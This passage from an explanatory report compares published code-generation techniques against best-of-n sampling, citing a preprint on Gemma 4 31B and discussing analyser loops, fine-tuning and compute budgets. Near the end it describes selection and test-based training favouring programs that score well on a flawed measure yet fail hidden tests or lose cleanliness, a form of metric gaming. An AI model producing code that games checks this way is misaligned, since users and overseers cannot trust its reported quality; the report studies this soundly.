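The broadest comparison applied 66 published techniques to one open model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. By point estimates, 51 of them improved on a single attempt in every quality measure they targeted. Compared with best-of-$n$ at about four calls per task, only CodeChain was better on its main target, maintainability, by more than the 95% margin of error. Another 22 techniques were worse by more than the margin, and the other 43 were within it. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two apparent wins.

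A second experiment compared ten techniques on four models, with equal budgets of four, eight or sixteen calls. An analyser loop, which feeds warnings back to the model for repair, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further, clearly beat best-of-$n$ only on the warnings that their own analysers count. They had no clear advantage in cognitive complexity (how hard the control flow is to follow), model judges' scores or security tests. A judge rated the analyser loop's code lower on every model.

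These results are a reason for caution about analyser scores, but they are weaker evidence about training than the count of 66 suggests. Only ten of the 66 techniques train the model, and the other 56 are applied to an already trained model. A trained model needs about one call per task, so comparing it with four samples puts it at a disadvantage. Against best-of-2, three of the ten training techniques did better on every targeted measure by point estimate. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for training, which a developer spends once, while a user spends compute on additional samples for every task.

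The study is a single-author preprint funded by the author's employer. Like the comparison of thirteen models, it scored maintainability on failing programs as well as passing ones. It equalised the number of calls but not the number of tokens. Across many comparisons, it consistently found that elaborate techniques seldom beat simple sampling. However, it tested one medium-sized model writing mostly short Python programs, which is a narrow basis for advice about agents working in large projects.

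Best-of-$n$ can also exploit a flawed measure. For both Gemma models in the second experiment, drawing more samples reduced the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests. With more candidates, the ranking rule is more likely to select an incorrect program that scores well.

Sampling also works less well when training has made clean programs rarer. If 40% of a model's passing programs are clean, four passing samples include at least one clean program 87% of the time. In the earlier example without a KL penalty, training on tests cut the clean share from 40% to about 11%, and four passing samples would then include a clean program only 36% of the time. A developer who plans to select for quality afterwards therefore still has a reason to preserve variety during training.
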